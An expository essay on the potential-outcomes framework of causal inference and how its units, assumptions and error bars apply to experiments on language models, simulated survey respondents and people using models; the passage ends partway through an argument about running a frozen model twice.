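# Potential outcomes and interventions on machine-learning systems

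## The potential-outcomes framework and its assumptions

The potential-outcomes framework is a way of defining cause and effect that statisticians developed for experiments on crops, pupils and patients. When a doctor says that a drug lowered a patient's blood pressure, she is comparing the patient's pressure after the drug with what it would have been at the same moment without it. Only one of those pressures occurs, so nobody can measure the effect directly. Much of the framework consists of assumptions that let researchers use other evidence in place of the missing outcome.

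Researchers who study machine-learning systems make claims of the same form. They report how rewording a question affects a language model's answer, how overwriting a number inside a network affects its output, or how adding documents to the training data affects the finished model. But unlike a patient, a trained network is a file that its owner can copy, restart and run twice. Researchers disagree about how much of the framework's difficulty this removes. The disagreement involves three questions that are easily confused: whether anyone can observe an effect, whether the treatment is definite enough to have a single effect, and whether a measured effect supports the claim that researchers draw from it.

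### Units, treatments and the missing outcome

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman wrote the idea down in 1923, in an essay on agricultural experiments: each plot of land has one yield for every treatment it might receive, and the farmer sees only one of them. Neyman kept to randomised experiments. Donald Rubin, in a 1974 article in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, carried the idea over to studies in which nobody assigns the treatments at random. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, then cut the theory down to a few definitions and called it "Rubin's model". (The earliest explicit statement Holland had found was a 1935 paper of Neyman's. The 1923 essay had no English translation until 1990.)

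Holland starts from a population of units, the things on which a treatment acts, such as people, households, plots of land, or pieces of laboratory equipment. In the simplest case there are two conditions, $t$ for treatment and $c$ for control, and every unit must be able to receive either. An effect is always the effect of one condition relative to another, so "The aspirin cured my headache" is incomplete until the speaker states the alternative, such as taking nothing or taking a different drug.

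Each unit $u$ then has two potential outcomes. $Y_t(u)$ is the value the outcome would take if $u$ received the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$ is the value it would take if $u$ received the control. The unit-level effect is the difference between them:

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

Only things that happen after the treatment have two potential values. A patient's age on the day of the operation is the same whatever the surgeon does next, so it can help describe the patient but cannot be an outcome.

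Holland calls the obstacle the fundamental problem of causal inference. No one can observe both $Y_t(u)$ and $Y_c(u)$ on the same unit, so no one can observe the effect on that unit. His plainest example is a particular fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and sits a test at the end. The school will learn only one of her two possible scores. Holland stresses the word "observe" because the effect of the new programme on this girl is well defined, and evidence may bear on it, even though the school cannot see it.

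The definition leaves open what counts as the same unit, and later writers were stricter about this. Guido Imbens and Donald Rubin (2015), in *Causality*, the opening chapter of their textbook, treat the same person at a different time as a different unit. If someone takes an aspirin on Monday and none on Tuesday, we observe one outcome for each of two units. She may have good reason to think the two days were alike, but that is an assumption about two units, and Imbens and Rubin consider it a basic mistake to build it into the definition of a unit. Their convention will matter a good deal for networks, where a second run often looks so much like the first that treating it as the same unit seems harmless.

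### Holding things constant

Holland describes two general ways around the fundamental problem. One, which he calls the scientific solution, is to assume that something stays the same. Suppose the unit is a room with a light switch, $t$ is flicking the switch, $c$ is leaving it alone, and the outcome is whether the light is on a moment later. Looking at the dark room and then flicking the switch reveals both potential outcomes, provided the light would have stayed off if the switch had been left alone. Most people would trust this experiment, and Holland agrees that this is natural, but he points out that their trust depends on that assumption. Nobody would trust the experiment if the light had been going on and off for no apparent reason beforehand, because it might have come on at that moment anyway.

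The ordinary version relies on two assumptions. *Temporal stability* means that $Y_c(u)$ does not depend on when the experimenter applies the control and measures the result. For example, a room that stayed dark a minute ago would stay dark now. *Causal transience* means that applying the control and measuring the result do not change $Y_t(u)$ afterwards. If both assumptions hold, an experimenter can apply $c$, measure, apply $t$, measure again and subtract. Temporal stability fails for the flickering light, and causal transience fails for the fourth-grader because a year of the standard programme changes how she would perform in the new one.

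Another route within the scientific solution uses two units and assumes *unit homogeneity*, meaning that $Y_t(u_1) = Y_t(u_2)$ and $Y_c(u_1) = Y_c(u_2)$. The experimenter can then treat one unit, leave the other alone, and take $Y_t(u_1) - Y_c(u_2)$ as the effect on either. Laboratory scientists argue for this assumption by carefully preparing their samples until they look identical in every respect that seems relevant. This makes homogeneity plausible but, as Holland insists, never proves it. The two routes are nearly the same under Imbens and Rubin's stricter notion of a unit, because the room now and the room a minute ago are then two units, and temporal stability is the assumption that they respond alike to the control.

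Holland remarks that the scientific solution has still taken science very far and that everyone relies on it daily. He argues only that an "effect" observed this way depends on an assumption as well as an observation, and that the assumption can fail without any sign in the two numbers.

### Averages, and who gets the treatment

Where units differ too much for that, as people do, the statistical solution gives up the single unit and aims at an average. The average effect over the population is

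$$T = E(Y_t - Y_c) = E(Y_t) - E(Y_c),$$

where $E$ is simply the mean over all the units. The second equality looks trivial, yet the whole method depends on it. The mean of $Y_t$ and the mean of $Y_c$ are separate quantities, so some units can supply information about one and other units information about the other. No unit has to supply both.

An example with four imaginary patients shows what can go wrong. The outcome is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not, and we suppose that both columns of potential outcomes are known.

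| Patient | $Y_c$ (no drug) | $Y_t$ (drug) | Unit-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The drug cures patient 1, does nothing for patient 2, and is unnecessary for patients 3 and 4, who would have recovered anyway. The average effect is 0.25.

Now suppose a doctor gives the drug only to patients 3 and 4. Both recover. Patients 1 and 2 go without, and neither recovers. Anyone who compares the groups finds a recovery rate of 1 with the drug and 0 without it, an apparent effect of 1, four times the true average. Holland calls this difference between the observed groups the *prima facie* causal effect. Writing $S$ for the condition each unit actually received, simple algebra splits it into two parts:

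$$E(Y_t \mid S=t) - E(Y_c \mid S=c) = E(Y_t - Y_c \mid S=t) + \big[E(Y_c \mid S=t) - E(Y_c \mid S=c)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the effect of the drug on the patients who took it, which is 0 here. The bracketed term is the difference the two groups would have shown if nobody had taken the drug, which is $1 - 0 = 1$. The apparent effect therefore comes entirely from which patients the doctor chose to treat.

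*Exchangeability*, which Holland calls independence, rules this out. It requires that the condition a unit receives be statistically independent of its potential outcomes. The treated and untreated units then have, on average, the same $Y_c$ and the same $Y_t$, so the difference between their observed means estimates $T$. Randomisation is the standard way to secure exchangeability, because the result of a coin flip does not depend on a patient's prospects.

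Randomisation gives the right answer on average, but a single draw can be far off. The six ways to pick two of the four patients for the drug produce apparent effects of −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their mean is exactly 0.25, the true average effect, but none of them equals 0.25, and one makes the drug look harmful. The doctor's misleading choice is also one of the six, so a fair draw could have produced it. Such draws are common with only four units and become rare as the number of units grows.

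Selection can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Imbens and Rubin give four patients who would survive 1, 6, 1 and 8 years on a drug and 7, 5, 5 and 7 years after surgery. Surgery adds two years on average. A doctor who knew these numbers would choose the better treatment for each patient, operating on the first and third and giving the drug to the second and fourth. The surgical patients would then live 6 years on average and the others 7, and an onlooker would conclude that surgery costs a year of life. The onlooker doesn't know the assignment mechanism, which is Imbens and Rubin's term for how each patient came to receive one treatment and not the other.

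Without randomisation, researchers often rely on a weaker assumption, exchangeability within groups of units that share the same pre-treatment characteristics. If the doctor chose by severity and otherwise at random, comparing treated and untreated patients of equal severity removes the bias. This comparison requires *positivity*, meaning that every treatment condition has a probability above zero within each group. NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* gives the example of a study of exercise and obesity in which bedbound participants have no chance of receiving the exercise, so the study provides no evidence about how exercise would affect them. Positivity also fails in the drug example if the doctor's rule was strict. Patients 1 and 2 could then never have received the drug, and no amount of data collected under that rule would show that it cures patient 1.

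The average effect can also differ from the effect on a single unit. Here the average is 0.25, which is not the effect for any of the four patients. Holland points out that if one particular unit is what matters, the average may be irrelevant however carefully it is estimated. The average equals every unit's effect under the assumption of *constant effect*, that the treatment adds the same amount to every unit's outcome. This assumption is weaker than unit homogeneity because it lets units start from different levels. Researchers can partly check it by splitting the population and estimating the average effect in each part. The average effect is 0.5 among patients 1 and 2 and 0 among patients 3 and 4, so the effect is not constant. Equal averages would have made the assumption more believable but would not have proved it. A constant effect also doesn't correct a biased comparison. If the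 treatment adds exactly $T$ to everyone's outcome but the treated units start from a better level, the observed difference is still wrong by the gap between the starting levels.

Neyman and the statistician R. A. Fisher quarrelled over this distinction in 1935. Fisher's hypothesis of "no effect" was that the treatment changes nothing on any plot. Neyman's was that the average over the field is unchanged, and he thought the question about single plots "uninteresting and academic". If a treatment helps half the plots and harms the other half by the same amount, Neyman's hypothesis is true and Fisher's is false.

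### The stable unit treatment value assumption

The table of four patients gives each patient two potential outcomes, which makes sense only if a patient's recovery depends on her own treatment and nobody else's, and if "the drug" is one thing. Rubin named this the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). He introduced it in *Comment on Randomization Analysis of Experimental Data* (1980), a discussion of D. Basu's paper on Fisher's randomisation test, and returned to it in his 1986 reply to Holland, "Which Ifs Have Causal Answers". Under his definition, which NHS England reproduces, the researcher assumes in advance that the value of $Y$ for unit $u$ under treatment $t$ is the same whatever mechanism assigns $t$ to $u$, and whatever treatments the other units receive. Alexis Diamond's *Thoughts on SUTVA (Part II)* quotes a 1990 passage in which Rubin says the assumption is usually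 violated because a treatment has versions that differ in effectiveness or because units interfere with one another.

*Interference* means that one unit's outcome depends on another unit's treatment. Imbens and Rubin describe two people with headaches in one room. If one goes without aspirin, that person's complaints keep the other's headache going. The two can take aspirin in four combinations, so each has four potential outcomes instead of two, and any of the six pairs of these outcomes might be called "the effect of aspirin on me". For the four patients above, there are sixteen possible assignments of the drug. With unrestricted interference, each patient would have sixteen potential outcomes, and any trial would reveal only one of them.

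Agricultural researchers met the problem of interference between units early, and left unfertilised guard rows between plots to keep fertiliser from leaching across. No such barrier is available for vaccines, because the benefit of a vaccination depends on how many other people have had one. In some early AIDS drug trials, patients shared their assigned pills with others in the hope of avoiding the placebo. The usual remedy is to enlarge the unit until it contains the interaction, for instance by comparing whole schools when pupils affect one another. Researchers can also test for interference directly, say by putting people into rooms in pairs and treating one person in some pairs and nobody in the others, but Imbens and Rubin point out that this test is valid only if the pairs do not affect one another. At some distance between units, researchers have to rely on knowledge from outside the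 data to rule out interference.

The other half of SUTVA rules out *hidden versions of a treatment*, which are different ways of carrying out the same nominal treatment that have different effects. Suppose one aspirin tablet is fresh and another has lost most of its strength. "The outcome if I take aspirin" then has two values, so the potential outcome is not well defined until we specify the tablet. Imbens and Rubin list several ways to fix this. The researcher can treat strong aspirin and weak aspirin as separate treatments. She can coarsen the outcome, recording only whether the patient lived or died, in the hope that the versions no longer differ. Or she can redefine the treatment as taking a tablet drawn at random from the bottle, which is a single, well-defined treatment but not the same one as taking a fresh tablet.

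How much it matters to ignore different versions of a treatment depends on what the study is for. *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, a paper on SUTVA in epidemiology, gives the example of a study that finds a large benefit from bicycle riding. Most of the rides went over hills, and the hills produced the benefit. Unaware of this, the researchers launch a programme of rides on flat ground, and the benefit fails to appear. This can happen even if the randomisation was sound, because the study measured an average over whatever mixture of rides happened to occur, and the programme used a different mixture. Rewording a prompt raises the same difficulty, since there are many ways to make what a researcher would call one change.

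A further condition, *consistency*, links potential outcomes to data. The recorded outcome for a unit is $Y_t(u)$ if it received $t$ and $Y_c(u)$ if it received $c$. This is mostly bookkeeping, but it assumes that "received $t$" picks out one value, and hidden versions of the treatment violate that assumption. The University of Oxford's *Causal assumptions* therefore treats SUTVA as the combination of consistency and no interference, and recommends judging the two separately.

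Some statisticians think the field makes too much of SUTVA. A blog post, *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), endorses a conference talk in which Spiegelman called it "mostly not necessary" for valid causal estimation. The post argues that serious practical work on interference now models spillovers between units directly instead of trying to show that they are absent. This is a fair description of a change in practice, and it fits Imbens and Rubin's description of SUTVA as one candidate among several possible restrictions. But a model of spillovers also rests on assumptions about who can affect whom and how, so it still requires knowledge from outside the data. The post also takes the second half of SUTVA to be the claim that potential outcomes are deterministic, and objects that real outcomes are random. Rubin's second half is about versions of treatment. Imbens and Rubin expressly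 permit a potential outcome to be random, provided that the unit and the treatment fix its distribution, and the Oxford text mentions a weaker variant designed for that purpose, Philip Dawid's stable unit treatment distribution assumption. The objection therefore applies to a deterministic reading of the framework but does not address the problem of treatment versions.

### What can be a cause

Holland concludes that a cause must be something the unit could have received or not received, because an effect is a difference between two outcomes of one unit. He and Rubin summarized this as "no causation without manipulation". The manipulation need only be possible in principle, so an experiment that would be unethical or too expensive to run still defines an effect. Observational studies try to estimate such effects.

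Holland contrasts three explanations of a good exam result. "She did well because her teacher coached her" fits the framework because she could have gone without coaching. "She did well because she is a woman" does not, on his view, because being a woman is an attribute of the unit, and changing it would produce a different unit. The sentence can only mean that women did better on average than men. "She did well because she studied" falls in between, and Holland leaves it unresolved. Nobody can verifiably assign studying, and forcing a student to sit in front of a book is a different treatment.

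Imbens and Rubin soften the rule by treating it as a matter of degree. They argue that a question about the effect of race is ill defined on its own but becomes answerable once someone specifies an intervention, such as changing the ethnicity that a curriculum vitae suggests to an employer. The answer then applies to that intervention. A futuristic change of chromosomes at conception would be a different intervention with its own effect, although both effects could be described as effects of "race".

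Holland also restricts his approach to the effects of a given cause and declines to build a theory around the causes of a given effect. Claims about the causes of an effect can be revised without end. Bacteria are said to cause a disease until someone finds that the toxins they produce are responsible, and then that certain chemical reactions are. The effect of inoculating an animal with the bacteria, relative to leaving it alone, stays the same through all these revisions, so an experiment can establish that effect while the mechanism remains unsettled.

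A second formalism, developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, starts from the system instead of the experiment. A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, giving its value as a function of the variables that directly affect it and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. An intervention that sets treatment $X$ to the value $x$, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the equation for $X$ with $X=x$ and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the example of the four patients, the doctor's rule is the equation for $X$. Under that rule, the recovery rate among patients who take the drug, $P(Y=1 \mid X=1)$, is 1, whereas the rate if everyone took it, $P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1))$, is 0.75. The corresponding figures for the untreated condition are 0 and 0.5, so the difference between the two $do$ quantities is the true average effect, 0.25. A potential outcome is the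 value that $Y$ takes for a unit once the equation for $X$ has been replaced, and *Probing potential priming*, a paper on causal methods in psychology, notes that Pearl's and Rubin's models are often mathematically equivalent. They differ on what may count as a cause. In Pearl's model, any variable with an equation can appear inside a $do$, while Holland regarded an arrow drawn from an attribute to an outcome as meaningless. Pearl's form is the natural one for studying a network, because the network's internal variables all have known equations, but it makes it very easy to write down an intervention without asking what the intervention would mean.

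### Terms from machine learning

A neural network computes an output from an input through many arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterward. The *prompt* is the text a user or researcher gives to a language model. A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output, and each number or vector it computes along the way is an *activation*, specific to that run on that input.

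A language model's forward pass ends in a score $z_i$ for every token, a token being a word or piece of a word that could come next. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The *sampling temperature* $\tau$ controls how evenly the probability is spread:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model would pick the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% at 0.5 and about 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always picks the highest-scoring token. Above zero, two runs of the same weights on the same prompt can give different answers even if no treatment has changed.

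## What counts as the unit

Suppose a researcher reports that adding the sentence "Check your work" to a prompt raises a language model's accuracy by 6 percentage points, but doesn't specify the unit. The 6 points might be an average over questions, over the many answers the model could give to one question, or over different models. One of these averages can be positive while another is zero, so readers need to know the unit to interpret her result.

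Studies that intervene on models, or with them, use at least five kinds of unit, and each gives the average effect a different population.

| Unit | Population that the average covers | A second observation |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt given to one frozen model (its weights stay fixed) | Prompts of the same kind | The same model on a different prompt |
| One sampled response | All the responses the model could give to that prompt at those settings | Another draw on the same prompt |
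| One model | Models of some stated kind | A different model |
| One simulated survey respondent | The personal profiles from which the researcher draws | The model's answer under a different profile |
| One person who uses a model | People like those in the study | A different person |

Strictly, the unit is each occasion on which the software samples a response. The response is the outcome, so calling it the unit is slightly loose. When the treatment is a change to training, the unit can also be a whole training run or a single document.

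### One model, 50 prompts, 1,000 responses

Suppose the researcher uses 50 exam questions as her prompts and gives each to one model 20 times, ten with the added sentence and ten without. She scores each of the 1,000 responses 1 if correct and 0 if not. For each question, she subtracts the accuracy without the sentence from the accuracy with it. The 50 differences average 6 percentage points.

How much she can trust this number depends on its *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. An interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate contains that quantity in 95% of studies. To calculate the standard error, we assume that the variance of repeated scores on one question is 1/6 on average across questions, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives for questions whose difficulty ranges evenly from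 impossible to certain. We also assume that the true effect of the sentence varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points.

If she asks only whether the sentence helps this model on these 50 questions, the questions are fixed and only the answers vary. Her sample size is 1,000, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}\left(\frac{1/6}{10}+\frac{1/6}{10}\right)} \approx 0.026,$$

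or 2.6 points. The interval runs from 0.9 to 11.1 points, so she can conclude that the sentence helps on this exam.

If she asks whether the sentence helps this model on exam questions in general, her 50 questions are themselves a sample, and a different 50 would have given a different average. The variation between questions now enters the formula:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}\left(0.20^2+\frac{1/6}{10}+\frac{1/6}{10}\right)} \approx 0.038.$$

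Her sample size is 50, and the interval, −1.5 to 13.5 points, includes zero. Asking the same questions more often would help only a little, because the standard error cannot fall below $0.20/\sqrt{50}$, or 2.8 points. She would do better to use the same 1,000 responses on 500 questions, asking each once with the sentence and once without, which would bring the standard error to 2.7 points.

If she wants to claim that the sentence helps language models in general, the unit is the model, and her sample size is 1 because she tested only one. Her data contain no information about how much the effect varies between models, so she cannot compute a standard error for this claim.

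The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two claims that an ordinary test score can support. *Benchmark accuracy* is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Either can be the right target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test with public questions, where only performance on those questions matters. But most people who read a benchmark score want to know about ability beyond the listed questions.

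The sample size also depends on how the researcher assigns the treatment. Suppose she had added the sentence to 25 of the questions and left the other 25 alone, still asking each question 20 times. The easier questions might then fall mostly on one side, and no amount of repetition would correct the imbalance. The statistician Leslie Kish's *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, applies to this problem, gives the cost:

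$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1).$$

Here $m$ is the number of responses per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same question. Under the difficulty assumption above, a third of the variance in scores lies between questions, so $\rho = 1/3$ and the design effect is 7.3. The 1,000 responses carry about as much information as one response to each of 136 questions, and the standard error of the effect is 8.6 points. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 3.2 points.

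Ecologists call this mistake *pseudoreplication*. It is hard to notice because it shrinks the estimate's apparent uncertainty without changing the estimate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the unit is a prompt together with its paraphrases and every response to them. In one measurement, counting each response separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a paper on scoring rules, deliberately makes the mistake to demonstrate it. The same average difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold when the analysis treats 90 related pairs of results as independent, but not when it groups them properly.

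Testing more models raises the sample size for a claim about models, but few studies test enough. According to *GYROval*, standard methods for grouped data need about 50 groups, and with panels of 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. It is also unclear what population such a panel represents. Developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, and Wang suspects that this similarity explains why results vary so little from one pair of models to the next. An average over fifteen popular models may not generalize far beyond those fifteen.

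### Error bars for comparing models

Benchmark questions often come in groups too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several questions wrong at once. When Miller wrote in 2024, most published scores on such tests had no error bars. Miller proposed treating the questions as a sample from an imaginary population and borrowed a standard remedy from the social sciences, the *clustered standard error*. Write $s_{i,g}$ for the score on question $i$ in group $g$, $\bar{s}$ for the average score, $n$ for the number of questions and SE for the ordinary standard error. Then

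$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_g \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (s_{i,g} - \bar{s})(s_{j,g} - \bar{s})}.$$

Each product compares two questions from one group. It is positive if the model did better than average on both or worse than average on both. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the correction is close to zero. If scores within a group are identical, each group counts as one observation. On scores from Anthropic's models, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points for DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 for MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, it raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51.

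When an evaluator compares two models on a benchmark, the question is the unit, and the treatment is having model A answer it instead of model B. If both models answer the same questions, she can subtract their scores question by question. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\text{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \text{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(x_A, x_B)}{n},$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on a question. Models usually find the same questions hard, so the covariance is positive and pairing makes the comparison more precise for free. Miller recommends it wherever it is practicable. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance.

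Wang later measured the gain on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The results for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, are typical. Two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the evaluator compares only their totals. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because the difference between two models usually varies more from answer to answer than from question to question. Averaging cannot remove the variation between questions. That variation also makes a training curve in which one model stays ahead of another at every step weaker evidence than it looks, since every point comes from the same questions.

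Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes most of the variation in answers, but Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In one worked example, the change moves the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the expected score at the original temperature.

Even when measured very precisely, the difference between A and B is a difference between two trained models. It does not show that the method behind A is better, because each method was used to train only one model.

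### Simulated respondents as stand-ins for people

Some researchers replace survey participants with a language model. The prompt describes, say, a 39-year-old American man with a college education, and the model answers as he might. A thousand such answers are not equivalent to a survey of a thousand people, as Lin (2027) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models. Answers from separate sessions may be independent draws from the model, but they all depend on one set of weights. If the model exaggerates how much Americans worry about the climate, the exaggeration affects all thousand answers. The wisdom of crowds arises when the mistakes of many independent guessers cancel out, and Lin cites a study in which simulated guessers failed to reproduce it because their mistakes were not independent. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large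 language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends planning sample sizes around distinct prompts or model runs instead of the raw number of outputs.

Adding simulated answers can make a wrong estimate look more certain. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, imagine a test question that 40% of real students can answer and 60% of simulated students answer correctly. With six or fewer simulated students, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 onward, it is narrow enough to exclude the true 40%. To decide how many simulated answers to use, they turn to similar questions that real people have already answered. They look for the largest number of simulated answers whose intervals still cover the human results often enough, and interpret it as the number of real people the model is worth.

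The errors discussed so far are in levels, such as the share of people who give a certain answer. An effect is a difference between two levels, and a simulation can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose 60% of people support a policy without seeing a campaign message and 64% support it after seeing one. A simulation that produces 50% and 54% is ten points off in each condition but gets the four-point effect right. If it instead produced 62% in both conditions, it would be only two points off in each but would show no effect.

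Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used an experiment that had randomised 59,508 people in 62 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to a control group. Three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and the text of any intervention, and predicted the participant's beliefs, policy support and willingness to act on a 100-point scale. In predicting individual answers, the models were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, close to the 23.0 and 23.7 points for two regressions fitted to human answers. In predicting the interventions' average effects, the models were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points and the regressions by 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the rank correlation between error on individual answers and error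 on average effects was only 0.10.

Li and Ji also chose prompts as a practitioner would have to, by how well the simulated answers matched real answers in the control group. The winning prompt, which showed the model six similar participants and their answers, gave the most realistic answers in all three models but made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error in the effect rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Two further experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realism and accurate effects. All three models are small and all three experiments concern the climate, so larger models or other subjects might give smaller errors. Even then, a researcher who checked only realism would not know when the estimated effects were wrong.

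Errors can arise when the model changes more than the experimenter intended. Lin describes a pricing experiment in which a model, given a price of \$8 for a product instead of \$5, inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had also changed. Simulated demand at first rose with the price. Stating the competitors' prices in the prompt fixes them but also draws unnatural attention to them.

A researcher can give one profile both treatments, which may seem to do away with missing potential outcomes, but both answers belong to the simulation. To reach people she needs further assumptions. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, state a sufficient set for A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies run between two versions of a product. They treat the model's answer $Y^*$ as a *surrogate* for the human outcome $Y$, much as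 a drug trial might use a blood test in place of survival. *Surrogacy* means that among people with the same characteristics $Z$ and the same $Y^*$, knowing which treatment they received adds nothing to a prediction of $Y$. *Comparability* means that $Y^*$ and $Z$ predict $Y$ in the same way in the human data and in the new simulation. If both hold, the researcher can learn from human data the function $\mu(z, y^*)$, the average human outcome for each combination of characteristics and model answer. With $S$ again standing for the condition received, the average effect on people is

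$$T = E[\mu(Z, Y^*) \mid S=t] - E[\mu(Z, Y^*) \mid S=c],$$

where both averages come from the simulation. The model's answers need not match human answers in level, because $\mu$ corrects for that.

Persson and colleagues tried this on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. In 417 of them, the site randomly showed visitors a headline phrased as a question or one that was not. Questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and the average of its predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, 39% of the human effect. The unit is a headline with its total clicks, and the model was estimating a typical user's behaviour, so neither the click data nor the predictions describe individual people.

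Calibrating on human data with two flexible methods raised the estimate to 0.079 and 0.072 points. Both estimates are still about a third short. Persson and colleagues say that calibration closes the gap, which is true only in the sense that the remaining difference could be chance. The calibration relied on human clicks from Upworthy's other headline tests. A company testing something new has no such clicks for the new treatment, and past data cannot establish that surrogacy will hold for it. Persson and colleagues conclude that an A/B test on a model is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to defend where replacing people would save the most.

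### People as units

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, using people as the units. An independent statistician randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The two groups worked in separate rooms, and the researchers blocked messaging, which limited interference between participants.

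The fundamental problem applies here as it does to Holland's fourth-grader. Each novice went through the eight weeks once and learned from them, so she cannot start again under the other condition. Hong and colleagues randomised 153 people, so the study has 153 units. The LLM group sent the models an average of 23 prompts per participant per day, tens of thousands in all, but these prompts do not add to the sample size.

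Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). We cannot tell whether any of the four would have failed without a model. The average effect is also very uncertain, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rate they saw in the group without models, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added afterward, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results therefore make a very large average benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for similar novices, but they are compatible with a moderate benefit or a slight harm.

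Randomisation makes the groups comparable only as they were assigned. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the whole LLM group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. But attendance came after assignment, and the models may have affected who kept coming, so those who stayed in the two groups need not be exchangeable. The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' finding that heavier users of the models did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

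## Whether both outcomes can be observed on a fixed model

The novices in the laboratory study had one attempt each, but a researcher who studies the model itself seems able to observe both outcomes. She can give it a question with the sentence "Check your work" added, record the answer, and then give it the same question without the sentence. She can then subtract one answer's score from the other's. If she has observed both outcomes this way, the fundamental problem of causal inference does not affect her experiment, and she does not need many of the methods statisticians developed to get around it.

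### The argument from running a model twice

The argument needs three premises.

1. The weights are frozen. A forward pass reads the weights and changes none of them, so the second run uses exactly the same numbers as the first.
2. The computation is deterministic. A forward pass is a fixed series of arithmetic steps, so the same weights and the same input give the same scores, and at a temperature of zero the software picks the same token. (Sampling at higher temperatures breaks this premise, and rounding differences can break it even at zero.)
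3. No state carries over. The software discards the activations when a run ends. This holds only if each run starts from an empty context. If the researcher asks both versions in one conversation, the second prompt contains the first answer, and the model resembles the fourth-grader who has already sat through a year of arithmetic.

Given these premises, the outcome depends only on the prompt $x_u$ and the condition. Writing $f$ for everything that stays fixed, we have

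$$Y_t(u) = f(x_u, t), \qquad Y_c(u) = f(x_u, c),$$

and the researcher can compute both. Suppose she does this for four exam questions and scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not.

| Prompt | $Y_c$ (question alone) | $Y_t$ (sentence added) | Unit-level effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

We had to suppose that someone knew both columns for the four patients, but here both columns are records of what the model did. Every prompt received both conditions, so selection could not bias the comparison and randomisation was unnecessary. The average effect for these four prompts is exactly 0.25, with no standard error.

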